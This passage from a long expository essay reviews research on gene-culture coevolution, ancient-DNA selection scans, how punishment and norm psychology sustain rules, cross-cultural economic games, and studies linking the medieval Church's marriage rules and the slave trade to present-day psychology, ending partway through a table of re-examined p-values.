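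So the same custom led to strong selection in some populations and little or none in others. Where people found a cultural solution, such as yoghurt, a genetic one brought less benefit. A custom that creates a new pressure on genes can also lead people to invent something that relieves it.

### Hundreds of selected variants

Kasser and colleagues note that many people see the evidence for gene-culture coevolution as limited to a few cases like this one. Other candidates they list also involve food or drink. The Inuit of Greenland are genetically adapted to a diet rich in fat from fish and marine mammals. Extra copies of the gene for amylase, an enzyme that digests starch, may have spread with farming. In East Asia, rice cultivation gave people more alcohol to drink, which may have favoured gene variants that change how the body processes it.

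*Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, April 2026) reports a much larger search. It analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people who lived in Europe and neighbouring parts of the Near East over the past 18,000 years, and from 6,438 modern people. The main difficulty in such work is distinguishing selection from migration. If a variant becomes more common in Britain between 4000 and 1000 BC, selection may have favoured it, or newcomers may have brought it with them.

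Akbari and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each person's DNA with everyone else's to predict how common a variant should be among people of that ancestry. For each of 9.7 million variants, they then tested whether knowing when the person lived improved the prediction. They took a steady rise or fall across the region as evidence of selection if it was more than ancestry could explain. To decide how strong a trend had to be, they checked how often variants with a given score on this test influence some trait in UK Biobank. The proportion rose with the score and then levelled off at about five times the usual rate, which suggested that nearly all variants beyond that point were under selection.

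By this standard they found 479 separate places in the genome where the probability of selection was above 99 percent. The best previous study had reported 21. Outside a cluster of immune genes that they treated separately, the median selection coefficient was 0.86 percent. They also re-examined 38 claims of human genetic adaptation from five earlier scans. Slightly more than half, 20, did not hold up, mostly because population mixing had produced false signals of selection. This check tested only whether selection had occurred, not what the variants did.

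Selection in a constant direction still accounts for only about 2 percent of the changes in variant frequency over the period. Drift, migration and selection that changed direction account for the rest, which supports Kasser and colleagues' complaint that the field has focused too much on selection.

Several results fit the idea that new ways of living created new selection pressures. Selection on immune and metabolic traits was stronger in the Bronze Age than before farming, plausibly because people ate new foods, lived in larger populations and spent more time near animals. But it is hard to predict from a custom which genetic variants will spread. The main genetic risk factor for coeliac disease, in which gluten from wheat damages the gut, rose in frequency from almost nothing to about 20 percent in the past 4,000 years, long after people in the region had begun to grow wheat. Exposure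 to some infection probably caused the rise.

### Genetic and cultural speed

The equation behind the trend test also shows how fast selection works. If p is the frequency of a variant, then p/(1 − p) is its odds. Leaving out the correction for ancestry, the model is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α + st

where α sets the present level, s is the selection coefficient and t is time. Akbari and colleagues measure t in units of two generations, or 58 years, because s in their convention compares people who have two copies of the variant with people who have none. Taus, Futschik and Schlötterer (2017), in *Quantifying Selection with Pool-Seq Time Series Data*, write the fitness of someone with two copies as 1 + s and of someone with one copy as 1 + hs. If one copy gives half the benefit, h is one half, and the logarithm of the odds rises by about s/2 per generation.

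For a variant to rise from 10 percent to 50 percent, its odds must increase ninefold, from 1:9 to 1:1. The natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. With s at 0.0086, the rise takes 2.2 divided by half of s, or 2.2/0.0043, which is about 511 generations. At 29 years per generation, that is nearly 15,000 years. The simpler calculation for the food-sharing camp treated s as the advantage of each copy, in which case the rise would take 255 generations, or about 7,400 years.

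The ancient data fit the slower rate better. For example, a variant that greatly raises the risk of tuberculosis fell from about 9 percent to 3 percent over roughly 3,000 years, with an estimated s of −1.9 percent. According to the equation, the fall should take about 3,500 years with s/2 and about 1,800 with the full s. At the slower rate, a variant with the median coefficient that stood at 10 percent when people first herded sheep and goats, more than 10,000 years ago, would have reached only about a third by today.

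Copying can produce the same rise within a lifetime. With a bias of 0.1, a cultural variant that starts at 10 percent passes 50 percent in the 23rd round of copying. That takes 23 years if each round takes a year, and less than 700 years even if each round takes a generation. The bias of 0.1 was an illustration, whereas 0.86 percent is an estimate from data. That estimate is high for selected variants in general, because the weakest selection goes undetected. Even the fastest genetic cases are slow by cultural standards. On Kerdoncuff and colleagues' assumptions, the Toda's milk variant took about 120 generations to rise from 8 percent to 61 percent.

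Evershed and colleagues report that milk consumption in China has grown more than 25-fold in five decades, although most of the population lacks lactase persistence. By comparison, a genetic variant that started at 10 percent frequency and had the median selection coefficient would have gained less than a tenth of a percentage point over the same period.

### Selection and the mind

Akbari and colleagues also asked which kinds of traits the selected variants affect. For each trait, they divided the share of inherited differences that these variants explain by the variants' share of all variants in the genome. A result of 1 means the selected variants matter no more for the trait than other variants do.

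| Kind of trait | Enrichment | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Blood, immune and inflammatory | 5.68 | 3.12 to 8.24 |
| Behavioural | 1.23 | 0.99 to 1.46 |
| Mental, psychiatric and nervous | 0.99 | 0.90 to 1.08 |

The effect is clear for the immune system. For behaviour, the interval just includes 1, so there may be a small effect or none. For psychiatric traits, the result is almost exactly what we would expect by chance.

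A different test did show changes related to the mind. Geneticists can predict part of a person's risk of schizophrenia, for instance, by adding up the effects of many variants that each raise or lower the risk very slightly. Akbari and colleagues calculated such predictors for the ancient people and found that, over ten thousand years, the average predictor for schizophrenia fell by 0.74 standard deviations, while those for intelligence test scores and years of schooling rose by 0.74 and 0.63. These standard deviations measure the spread of the predictor among people today, not the spread of the trait itself.

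The two tests can both be right. Thousands of variants influence the brain, and if selection acts on a trait affected by so many variants, it changes each one's frequency too little to detect individually. The shifts become visible only when researchers add them together. For schizophrenia, Akbari and colleagues had to remove 825 places in the genome from the analysis before the trend disappeared. The trend for schooling remained when they used genetic effects measured in East Asian people, whose ancestry patterns are unrelated to those of ancient Europe. It also remained, though more weakly, in data that compare members of the same family. Unnoticed migration is therefore an unlikely explanation.

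It is much harder to say what selection was favouring. Researchers built the predictors from data on people in modern industrial societies, but for most of the period nobody in the region went to school, took an intelligence test or had a household income. The variants that raise the schooling predictor overlap heavily with those that protect against traits related to diabetes, so selection may have acted on metabolism and changed the schooling predictor as a side effect. The predictor for brain volume showed no trend. Most of the rise in the cognitive predictors happened more than 2,000 years ago, and the schooling predictor has fallen in Iceland over the past century. The Broad Institute, one of the institutions involved, warns in its announcement, *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution*, that the results "do not mean that Europeans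 evolved to be smarter or healthier".

These findings also don't support comparisons between living groups. Akbari and colleagues measured change over time only within West Eurasia, so their trend can't show that people elsewhere changed less, or differently. David Reich, the study's senior author, expects that some of the same pressures acted on people in many parts of the world. The genetic predictors also work poorly across populations. Variants that occur together in one population may not do so in another, so a score built from European data can differ between two groups for reasons unrelated to the trait. Even a sound genetic predictor would leave out schooling, nutrition and other environmental influences on how people live and perform.

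### From digestion to values

Lactase persistence shows that human biology kept changing after people became farmers, and that their customs helped to direct the change. It falls far short of showing that farming peoples evolved, say, a stronger respect for property. Researchers know which letter of DNA matters for lactase persistence, what it does in the gut and roughly when it became common. They know none of these things about respect for property. Milk leaves traces in pots, which hold no comparable evidence of attitudes, and none of the twelve complex traits that Akbari and colleagues highlight is a value. Researchers would have to build a genetic predictor for a value from present-day surveys. They would then face the same problem as with household income, because the variants might have had quite different effects in a Neolithic village.

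The reasons for selection are uncertain even in the milk case. For decades, the leading explanations held that milk improved people's diet, but current evidence points to famine, disease or how much fresh milk people drank. Scholars can easily suggest reasons why a social disposition would have helped people in the past, but they have far less evidence to test them with.

When a custom causes trouble, people can also usually change the custom long before selection changes them, as herders did by making yoghurt. Selection can reshape a disposition only if the pressure continues in the same direction for hundreds of generations. Even the pressure from disease did not always do so, since the tuberculosis variant became more common for about 6,000 years and then began to decline. Attitudes that became common with the spread of money or printing are too recent for selection to have changed the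 genes behind them much, however much genes contribute to differences between individuals. The argument from milk is more plausible for social rules that may be far older than dairying, such as rules about sharing meat and punishing cheats. If people who broke those rules regularly lost food, allies or mates, selection could have favoured a readiness to learn and follow them.

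## How norms arise and become motives

Natural selection could favour a readiness to follow social rules only if people who broke them suffered for it, so most accounts of how norms arise begin with enforcement.

### Why punishment can stabilise almost any rule

Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, showed that enforcement can keep nearly any behaviour in place. A simple version of the reasoning needs four quantities. Following the rule costs a person c, m other people punish anyone who breaks it, each of them inflicts a loss of p, and people notice a breach with probability q. Following the rule then pays when

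qmp > c

The left side is the total punishment a rule-breaker can expect. The content of the rule matters only through c, the cost to the person who complies, so it makes no difference whether the rule helps or harms everyone else.

In a hypothetical village of 30 adults, everyone is supposed to spend a day each year repairing the irrigation channel. Each worker gives up 10 units by doing so and adds 30 units to the harvest, which the villagers share equally. The worker gets 1 unit back, for a net loss of 9. If everyone works, each person ends up 20 units ahead, but each would do better still by staying at home while the others worked. If some villagers refuse to help anyone who skips the work, and each refusal leaves the shirker 2 units worse off, five such villagers are enough to make working the better choice, as long as people notice every absence. A shirker would then save 9 units by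 staying at home but lose 10 from the refusals.

In another village of the same size, everyone is supposed to burn a patch of forest each year to honour the ancestors. Burning a patch takes 10 units of work and destroys 30 units of wild food, including 1 that the person who lit the fire would have eaten. If everyone complies, each villager loses 40 units a year. Six punishers can keep the custom going, because together they take 12 units from anyone who refuses, and that person would lose only 11 by burning. The channel rule leaves people 60 units better off than the burning rule, yet the burning rule needs only one more punisher. If people notice half of all breaches, the channel rule needs ten punishers and the burning rule needs twelve.

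Either village could also have ended up with no rule, since nobody gains by complying when nobody punishes. A group's rule may therefore depend more on its history than on what its members like. Once everyone complies, the punishers seldom have to act. An observer would see thirty people burning forest without complaint, and a system that inferred values from behaviour might conclude that they enjoy it.

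### Who punishes the people who don't punish?

Punishing usually leaves the punisher worse off too. Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain that punishers provide a public good, which also benefits people who comply but never punish. Suppose a punisher loses 1 unit each time he punishes someone, and that villagers forget their duties one time in twenty. With 29 neighbours, he loses about 1.5 units a year. Someone who does his share of the digging but leaves the punishing to others avoids that loss. If villagers copy whoever is doing best, punishers will dwindle until too few remain to enforce the rule.

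One solution is to treat a failure to punish as another breach. If ten villagers also withdraw help from anyone who lets a shirker off, that person loses 20 units to save 1.5. But then somebody has to punish those who fail to punish the non-punishers, and so on. Henrich and Boyd proposed that conformity stops this regress. As long as lapses are rare, people have fewer occasions to punish at each further level, so they save less by not punishing. At some level the saving is so small that even a weak tendency to copy the majority outweighs it, and punishment at that level supports all the levels below.

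Punishers can also lose less by acting together. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) presents a model in which people signal that they are willing to punish, and punish only if enough others signal too. Each punisher loses less as more people join in. This also helps explain how punishment could begin, which is harder to explain than how it lasts.

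Fowler (2005) challenged the claim that punishment can stabilise "anything else". People in his model can opt out of the joint activity and live on a small fixed income. Punishers penalise both shirkers and those who contribute without punishing, and they come to dominate the population. But they can sustain only activities that leave people better off than opting out. Villagers who could easily leave would abandon the forest-burning village. The result is reassuring only where leaving is a real option, and for much of history a person without a group had poor prospects, while a child alone has none.

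### Competition between groups

If punishment can stabilise both good and bad rules, it can't by itself explain why so many norms support cooperation. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich attribute this to cultural group selection. Groups settle on different norms, and some norms help a group to prosper. Prosperous groups may conquer or absorb their neighbours, or the neighbours may imitate them. Over time, the norms that helped these groups prosper become more common.

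Biologists have long doubted that selection between groups has much effect on genes, because migration makes the groups too alike genetically. Differences in norms can survive migration better, because a newcomer to the irrigation village keeps her genes but soon learns to turn up for the digging. Selection between groups can still be slow. If villages meet at random once a generation, and a village with the channel rule persuades a village without it in one in ten of their meetings, the rule spreads among villages as slowly as a mildly preferred variant that people copy only once a generation.

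Part of the dispute is over the meaning of "group selection". Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) apply the term wherever inherited differences exist at some level above the individual. By this definition, a chief who copies a richer neighbour's law contributes to group selection even if no group has died out. Someone who accepts that such borrowing happens may still doubt that groups replaced each other often enough to shape human psychology.

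A more substantial objection is that cooperation may not need competition between groups. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) traced the problem of the reluctant punisher to three unrealistic assumptions in earlier models: that punishers respond to every offence, that offenders have no chance to reform, and that people stay in a single group for life. In simulations where punishers acted only some of the time, offenders could cooperate afterwards to avoid more punishment, and people belonged to several overlapping groups, punishment and cooperation evolved through advantages to individuals. A punisher gets some of the benefit when her neighbour reforms. These simulations show that group selection is not necessary for cooperation, though they leave open how much it contributed.

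Most models of cultural evolution also leave out power. They assume that people choose whom to copy, but a ruler with soldiers can impose a rule that benefits mainly himself. The inequality qmp > c will hold with only a few punishers if each can inflict a large enough loss. Competition between groups wouldn't necessarily remove such a rule. Such competition favours whatever makes a group stronger or more widely imitated, which could include loyalty to a tyrant or a desire to raid neighbouring groups.

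### How a rule becomes a motive

So far the villagers comply because they fear the consequences. But most people who refrain from stealing do not feel that they are avoiding a fine. To explain this, Chudek and Henrich (2011) propose in *Culture-gene coevolution, norm-psychology and the emergence of human prosociality* that humans evolved a "norm-psychology", a set of inherited adaptations for working out the local rules, remembering them, following them, enforcing them and making amends after breaking them.

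The argument begins with groups that already enforce culturally learned rules. A child who is slow to learn these rules will annoy the neighbours more often, and may grow up with fewer allies and poorer marriage prospects. Genes that make children alert to rules therefore spread. Because the rules differ between groups and change over time, genes for following one particular rule would often be useless or harmful, while a general ability to learn whatever rules are in force would stay useful. This answers a difficulty raised by the evidence on milk, which is that selection needs a pressure lasting hundreds of generations. Living under enforced norms can provide that lasting pressure even if the individual norms change.

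People can benefit from internalising a rule, or wanting to follow it for its own sake, because they misjudge their chances of being caught breaking it. Suppose that breaking a rule gains someone 10 units, that being caught loses them 60, and that people who think nobody is watching are wrong one time in five. Someone who cheats whenever nobody seems to be watching loses 2 units on average each time. Someone who would feel bad about cheating avoids that loss and doesn't spend time looking for opportunities to cheat. Shame can also prompt an offender to make amends before others turn against him, and anger makes people punish offenders without calculating what they themselves stand to lose.

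The related self-domestication hypothesis, which Henrich and Muthukrishna (2021) review alongside norm psychology, holds that groups made humans tamer over many generations by punishing or excluding their most aggressive members. *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* (2024) models motives directly by letting norms alter the utility people get from their actions. In the model, such a psychology can evolve through cultural group selection, either where norms encourage punishment or where people already tend to do what is common. Chudek and Henrich's basic mechanism may not need selection between groups, because once a group enforces its rules, members who learn them quickly have an advantage over those who learn them slowly. Competition between groups matters more for explaining why the rules are so often cooperative.

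If the account is right, a norm can turn into a value. A dinner guest who at first brought wine to avoid embarrassment may come to care about bringing it, and keep doing so in a country where nobody expects it. Evidence that people follow norms when nobody can punish them would support this.

### Economic games across societies

Experimenters have looked for such evidence with games played for real money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum with another, who can accept the offer or reject it and leave both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, and a proposer who knew this would offer almost nothing. In the dictator game, the recipient cannot refuse. In a public goods game, players can put money into a common fund, which the experimenter increases by half or doubles and then divides equally among all players, whether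 or not they contributed.

University students in many countries play the ultimatum game similarly, with average offers of 40 to 50 percent. In 1996 Joseph Henrich found that the Machiguenga, who farm and forage in the Peruvian Amazon, offered far less. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, followed this up in 15 small-scale societies. Players did not know who their partners were, played once, and typically divided a day's wages or more. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money, among the Machiguenga and the Quichua of Ecuador, to 58 percent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Responders varied just as widely:

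| People | Average offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Orma, Kenya | 44% | 2 of 56 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |

People in none of the societies behaved as if they cared only about money. The dictator game gives the clearest evidence, because the recipient can't retaliate. The Orma, Hadza and Tsimane gave away 31, 20 and 32 percent on average, and few or none kept everything, the most common choice among students.

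Many people seemed to play by the rules of a familiar activity. The Orma recognised the public goods game as a *harambee*, a collection for a local road or school, and contributed generously. Some Au offered more than half, and others turned such offers down. In Au society, accepting a large gift puts the receiver in the giver's debt. Neighbours could also differ sharply. The Achuar and Quichua of one Ecuadorian community intermarry, and the experimenter paired them at random, so proposers from both peoples faced the same chance of rejection. The Achuar still offered 43 percent, while the Quichua offered 25 percent.

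To explain the differences, Henrich and colleagues ranked the societies on how much people's livelihoods depended on cooperating with non-relatives, and on an index that combined market exchange, settlement size and political complexity. The two rankings together accounted for 47 percent of the variation in average offers. Age, sex, wealth and schooling did not consistently predict individuals' behavior.

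*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, 2010) reported a second round of experiments, with a partly new team, better measures and 2,148 participants from 15 populations, ten of them new. This round added a game in which a third player could pay to punish a stingy divider. Henrich measured market integration as the share of a household's calories that was bought rather than grown, hunted or fished. Average dictator offers ranged from 26 to 47 percent, and market integration alone accounted for about half of the variation between populations. Across the three games, offers were roughly 2 to 3.4 percentage points higher for each 20-point increase in the percentage of calories bought.

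Followers of Islam or Christianity offered about 6 to 10 percentage points more than other participants in the dictator and ultimatum games, but not in the game with a third-party punisher. This result is weak because close to nine in ten participants belonged to one of these religions, leaving few others for comparison, and because the difference disappeared once the analysis controlled for continent. Henrich calls any conclusion about religion tentative. Other institutions might also matter besides markets and world religions, including kinship and Church rules on marriage.

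The finding on punishment fits the theory of enforcement better. In communities of about 50 people, the model predicts that most players would not punish even an offer of nothing. In communities of 5,000, it predicts that the most common response is to punish any offer below an equal split. In a small camp, everyone knows who is stingy and can avoid them, but in a town reputations do not spread as far, so strangers may have to punish them.

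### What the games measure

It isn't clear that markets make people fairer. Fair-minded groups may find it easier to trade, or something else may cause both, and Henrich and colleagues accept that they cannot determine the direction of causation from their data. Within societies, the link between markets and fairness is often absent. Wage work made no difference to ultimatum offers in six of the groups, and people in Tsimane villages near the market town played no differently from those in remote ones, although play did differ between villages. These results are easier to explain if fairness depends on a community's norms than if contact with markets changes people one at a time. If norms are the explanation, the relevant community may be smaller than an ethnic group.

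The procedures also varied in the first round. The experimenter among the Aché compared the game to sharing meat, which may well have encouraged generosity. Some samples were tiny, and the Kazakh sample had only ten pairs. Different procedures can hardly explain all the variation in offers, since the Machiguenga offered 26 percent and students in Los Angeles offered 48 percent under the same experimenter and the same rules. The second round standardised its methods and found a similar pattern. Participants may still have doubted that their choices were anonymous, or worried about what the researcher would think of them.

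A low offer in an anonymous cash game does not show that a people is ungenerous. The Hadza share meat extensively, though not without complaint, and hunters sometimes wait until dark to bring a kill into camp unseen. The game removes the watching neighbours, as well as the kinship and friendship that normally guide sharing. Henrich interprets such games as measuring norms for dealing with people outside lasting relationships. An AI system trained on these data to learn how fair the Hadza are would learn only how some of them divide money with an anonymous person.

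Guala (2010) raises a broader doubt about experiments on punishment. He distinguishes weak reciprocity, in which people punish or reward when it benefits them in the long run, from strong reciprocity, in which they do so even at a net loss. Laboratory players often show strong reciprocity, but Guala finds no good evidence that it sustains cooperation in the small societies anthropologists study. People there tend to act together or use methods that demand little of the punisher, such as gossip and avoidance. Boyd and Richerson's result still holds, because it depends on how much the offender loses, and a punishment that demands little of the punisher can still hurt the offender badly. Guala's criticism is a stronger objection to the idea that humans evolved to punish strangers even at a net loss to themselves.

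### When children start to follow local norms

If people acquire norms as they grow up, children in different societies should start out fairly alike and grow apart. House, Kanngiesser and colleagues tested this in *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (2019) with 833 children aged 4 to 17 and 255 adults in eight societies, including the Hadza, the Shuar of Ecuador, and residents of Berlin, Phoenix and the Indian city of Pune. Each participant could either take two rewards and leave none for an absent stranger, or take one and leave one. Among adults, 54 percent of the Americans chose the equal split, compared with only 20 percent of the Shuar and the Hadza. Adults were more likely to choose it if people in their society tended to judge generosity correct, even after the analysis controlled for their own opinion.

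Children's choices began to resemble those of local adults at about age 8, and the relationship became statistically reliable at around 10. In six of the societies, some children first watched a video in which a local adult called the equal split right and the selfish choice wrong, or the reverse. House and colleagues estimate that a child who would otherwise share half the time would share about 81 percent of the time after the generous message and about 26 percent after the selfish one. The effect of the generous message became reliable at about 6 or 7 and seemed to grow with age. Children in Berlin and Phoenix already responded to the messages at 4.

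The children became more willing to follow a new rule, even when it went against their own interest, at about the age when their ordinary choices came to match those of local adults. House and colleagues conclude that a universal psychology for norms produces different behaviour in different places. The evidence that this willingness grows with age was modest, and the study compared children of different ages rather than following the same children. In Pune and on Tanna, a Pacific island, older children shared less than adults did, perhaps because adults there disagreed about what was right. The youngest children in Berlin and Phoenix may also have been doing what they thought an adult wanted, which would be obedience more than an internalised norm.

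### Heyes's alternative

A capacity can appear in every society without having evolved for its present purpose. Children in many countries learn to read at similar ages, but writing is too recent for natural selection to have produced a specialized capacity for reading. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks the capacity for norms is also partly inherited through culture. She calls mental skills inherited this way cognitive gadgets, and defends the approach against her critics in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company* (Heyes, 2022).

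Heyes starts from observable behaviour, namely complying with norms, enforcing them and commenting on them. She attributes much of compliance and enforcement to general learning processes that humans share with many other animals. A toddler whose parents smile when she shares and frown when she grabs will come to feel good about sharing, as she would about anything that regularly brought smiles. Commentary, such as saying "that's not fair" or arguing over whether a rule applies, requires explicit thought about rules. On Heyes's account, children build that ability out of reasoning and an understanding of other minds, through years of conversation with people who already have it. Each generation therefore has to develop the ability again, although the general learning processes are inherited genetically.

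The findings of House and colleagues are consistent with both accounts. Children everywhere grow up among adults who praise, scold and explain, so a learned capacity could also appear at similar ages. The earlier response in Berlin and Phoenix might reflect more adult coaching, which would fit Heyes's account, but an inherited capacity can also develop faster with practice.

Infants and toddlers may provide better evidence, because they have had less time to learn. Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy (2023) accept many of Heyes's criticisms of the inherited view but find her alternative too sparse. They propose that children start with richer abilities and motives than general learning provides, but without a full system specialised for norms. They argue that this middle position best fits the evidence from early development. House and colleagues cite studies in which children between 18 months and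 4 years enforce rules on others and recognise that different groups follow different rules. A child who objects when someone else breaks a rule, despite having nothing to gain, seems to be doing more than seeking approval. Heyes could answer that even a 3-year-old has had a lot of feedback about rules.

Other replies move further from the inherited view. Westra and Andrews (2023) are sympathetic to Heyes but think an even wider range of psychological and environmental processes contributes. Kish Bar-On and Lamm (2023), in *Neither Human Normativity Nor Human Groupness Are in Humanity's Genes*, extend the argument to the human tendency to form groups. Pain (2023), in *Gadgets meet artefacts*, asks when in prehistory people began to comment on each other's conduct, since the gadget can't be older than that. He discusses the idea that norms began as standards for making tools correctly, and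 that better tools and more elaborate norms then reinforced each other. Archaeologists may be able to test part of this because stone tools survive, but a well-made hand axe is evidence only that its maker had a standard, not that people criticized makers who fell short of it.

The disagreement matters for what could change in future, including whether the capacity to learn norms is stable enough to serve as an anchor. Suppose adults in some society largely stopped explaining rules to children and arguing with them about fairness. On Chudek and Henrich's account, the children would still look for rules and feel ashamed of breaking them, though the rules they found might be different. On Heyes's account, they would still learn what brings reward or trouble, but they would be worse at thinking about a rule as a rule, and so at asking whether it was a good one.

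## How institutions shape psychology

Children learn norms from the people around them, so a change in who those people are, or in what they reward, can change what the next generation cares about. Institutions, meaning durable sets of rules for some part of social life, can bring about both kinds of change. The most widely discussed claim is that the medieval Church made Europeans more independent-minded and more trusting of strangers by forbidding cousins to marry. Much of the evidence for such claims comes from large surveys, and critics dispute the statistics. Some comes from smaller studies that are closer to experiments.

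### From marriage rules to motives

In a hypothetical farming village, a clan owns the land. A young man's uncles decide which field he works and which cousin he marries. His relatives help with his harvest and feed him if he falls ill. He does well by obeying his elders and putting family first, and he has reason to be wary of a trader no relative can vouch for. Then a new authority bans marriage between cousins and makes each couple set up its own household. The man's children have to marry into families they don't know. Over a few generations the clan breaks up, and people come to rely on neighbours, employers and customers outside the family, so a reputation for dealing fairly with anyone helps them more than an uncle's approval does.

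As in the food-sharing camp, behaviour can change without values changing. The man's great-grandchildren may only be responding to their circumstances, or they may believe, perhaps correctly, that most strangers are honest. Their values have changed only if they now want to be independent and impartial for its own sake. Researchers can partly separate these cases by studying people who have left an institution, or whose parents did, because behaviour that is only a response to circumstances should fade once the circumstances change.

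### The WEIRD thesis

Psychologists have mostly studied people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. In 2010 Joseph Henrich and his colleagues argued that such people are unusual by world standards. One of their examples, according to Harvard Magazine's *Can the Catholic Church Help Explain Western Psychology?*, was that caution about risking money might be a recent development in industrial societies rather than part of human nature. Henrich did not try to explain at the time why Western psychology was so unusual.

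He and three co-authors proposed an explanation in 2019 in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (Schulz, Bahrami-Rad et al.). They point out that most Europeans once lived much like other farming peoples, with clans, cousin marriage and men who had several wives. From about AD 500 the Western Church, which became the Roman Catholic Church, began to forbid marriages that maintained alliances between families, such as a widow's marriage to her husband's brother. It then extended the ban, which by early in the second millennium covered sixth cousins and in-laws. It also opposed arranged marriage, legal adoption and polygamy, which left many family lines without legitimate heirs. By 1500 much of Europe lived in small households headed by a married couple. The Eastern Church, which became the Orthodox Church, adopted some of these rules but never the broad ban on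 cousin marriage, and it was slower to enforce them.

To test the idea, Schulz and colleagues needed a measure of how tightly kinship organised each society. Their kinship intensity index averages five features:

- a preference for marrying cousins
- marriage of one man to several women
- extended families living together
- descent traced through only the mother's or only the father's side
- relatives living close together, or people marrying within their own community

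The data come from the Ethnographic Atlas, which describes 1,291 societies as they were before industrialisation, on average around 1900. Schulz and colleagues also collected twentieth-century rates of cousin marriage and calculated how long each population had lived under the Western or Eastern Church in the Middle Ages. They adjusted for later migration, so Australia's score mostly reflects European history.

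They compared these measures with 24 psychological outcomes. Some come from survey answers, for example on whether children should learn obedience. Others come from laboratory tasks or records of behaviour, such as blood donations and the parking tickets that United Nations diplomats left unpaid while they had immunity.

### Countries, regions and immigrant families

Across countries, time under the Western Church correlates at 0.63 with a scale that combines 17 of the outcomes. After adjusting for geography, an additional 500 years under the Church is associated with differences of 0.80 to 1.15 standard deviations in several outcomes, including how much importance people give to tradition and how far they trust outsiders compared with family and neighbours. It is also associated with a 91 percent lower rate of cousin marriage. One outcome, the importance of behaving properly, showed no relation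 to any of the historical measures.

Countries also differ in wealth, law and government, so Schulz and colleagues next compared 440 regions within 36 European countries. A thousand more years under the Western Church went with scores only about a tenth of a standard deviation higher on individualism and trust, and lower on conformity. This standard deviation is across individuals, who vary far more than country averages do, so the figure is not directly comparable with the country results, but the difference is still small. If we choose one person at random from each of two regions a thousand years apart in exposure, the one from the region with longer exposure will score higher on individualism or trust about 53 percent of the time. The pattern remained within the formerly socialist countries, and after controls for Roman roads, medieval universities and population density in AD 500.

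The differences within Italy are larger. In provinces with almost no cousin marriage, more than 60 percent of households use cheques and the average household keeps less than 15 percent of its financial wealth in cash. Where cousin marriage is most common, fewer than 30 percent use cheques and cash makes up about 40 percent of financial wealth. Provinces with twice the rate of cousin marriage have about eight fewer bags of donated blood per 1,000 people, against an average of 28. The relationship with blood donation held after controls for schooling and for the borders of the old kingdoms of Naples and Sicily, so it is not only a contrast between north and south.

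The most informative comparison is among more than 13,000 people born in European countries to immigrant parents. They grew up under the same national laws as other residents, but their families came from places with different histories. An additional thousand years under the Western Church in the mother's home country was associated with a difference of 16 to 29 percent of a standard deviation in individualism, conformity, trust and expectations of fair treatment. These people had never lived under their ancestors' institutions, so their parents or communities must have passed something on. In a smaller sample, Schulz and colleagues compared people whose families came from the same country but spoke languages of different ethnic groups. Those from groups with more intensive kinship were again less individualistic and more conformist, though the results for trust and fairness were less certain.

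Genes could account for some of what families pass on, and Schulz and colleagues do not rule this out. They consider cultural transmission central because the psychological differences follow fairly recent events, even within countries. Genetic selection is slow, which supports their view.

The same immigrant data pose a problem for the Church explanation. If the ban on cousin marriage caused the change, the Eastern Church should have had a weaker effect than the Western Church. Across countries it did. Among the children of immigrants, however, the estimated effect of the Eastern Church is larger for individualism, conformity and trust, and smaller only for expectations of fair treatment. These estimates are too imprecise to establish that the Eastern Church mattered more, but they are compatible with explanations that have little to do with cousin marriage, such as some other feature of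 Christian societies or differences in which families emigrated.

### The slave trade and mistrust

A more violent institution may have had the opposite effect on trust. Nunn and Wantchekon (2009), in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, combined a 2005 survey of Africans with estimates of how many people slave traders had shipped from each ethnic group between 1400 and 1900. They found lower trust today among members of the groups that lost the most people. At first, states captured most slaves in raids and wars. As insecurity spread, individuals began to kidnap, trick and sell one another, including friends and relatives. Nunn and Wantchekon suggest that it became sensible to distrust others, and that parents and communities passed this distrust on after the trade had ended.

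Mistrustful groups might have sold more of their members in the first place, which would reverse cause and effect. Nunn and Wantchekon addressed this by using the distance between the coast and the place where a respondent's ancestors lived, because groups near the coast were more exposed to slave ships whatever their level of trust. They held constant the respondent's current distance from the coast. The method works only if ancestral distance affects trust through the slave trade alone, but coastal peoples also had more contact with European traders and missionaries. Several checks suggested to them that the assumption was sound.

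They also looked at people who had moved away from their ancestral homes. Most of the effect seemed to depend on a person's ancestry rather than on local government or other conditions where the person now lives. As with the children of immigrants, this suggests that the effect comes from something people learned from their families or ethnic communities.

### Neighbouring places as repeated evidence

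Both studies belong to research on historical persistence, which traces present differences between places to events long ago. Conley and Kelly (2024) re-examined 30 such studies, including these two, in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (published in the *Journal of International Economics* in 2025). They are mainly concerned that nearby places tend to be alike, so each adds less evidence than it seems to.

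They illustrate this by simulating 250 imaginary towns scattered over a map. Each town has values for two unrelated variables that vary fairly smoothly across the map. When neighbouring towns resemble each other to a realistic degree, the 250 towns provide about as much information about a variable's average as 12 independent towns would. A standard test that ignores this resemblance finds a significant relationship between the two variables in 38 percent of simulations, when it should do so in about 5 percent.

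Conley and Kelly then reran one leading regression from each study. They removed broad geographical patterns and used methods that allow for resemblance between neighbours. The table shows the resulting p-values. A p-value is the probability of finding a relationship at least as strong as the observed one if none existed. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

| Relationship tested | Original | With simple regional controls | With full spatial controls |
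|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship intensity and individualism, across countries | below 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
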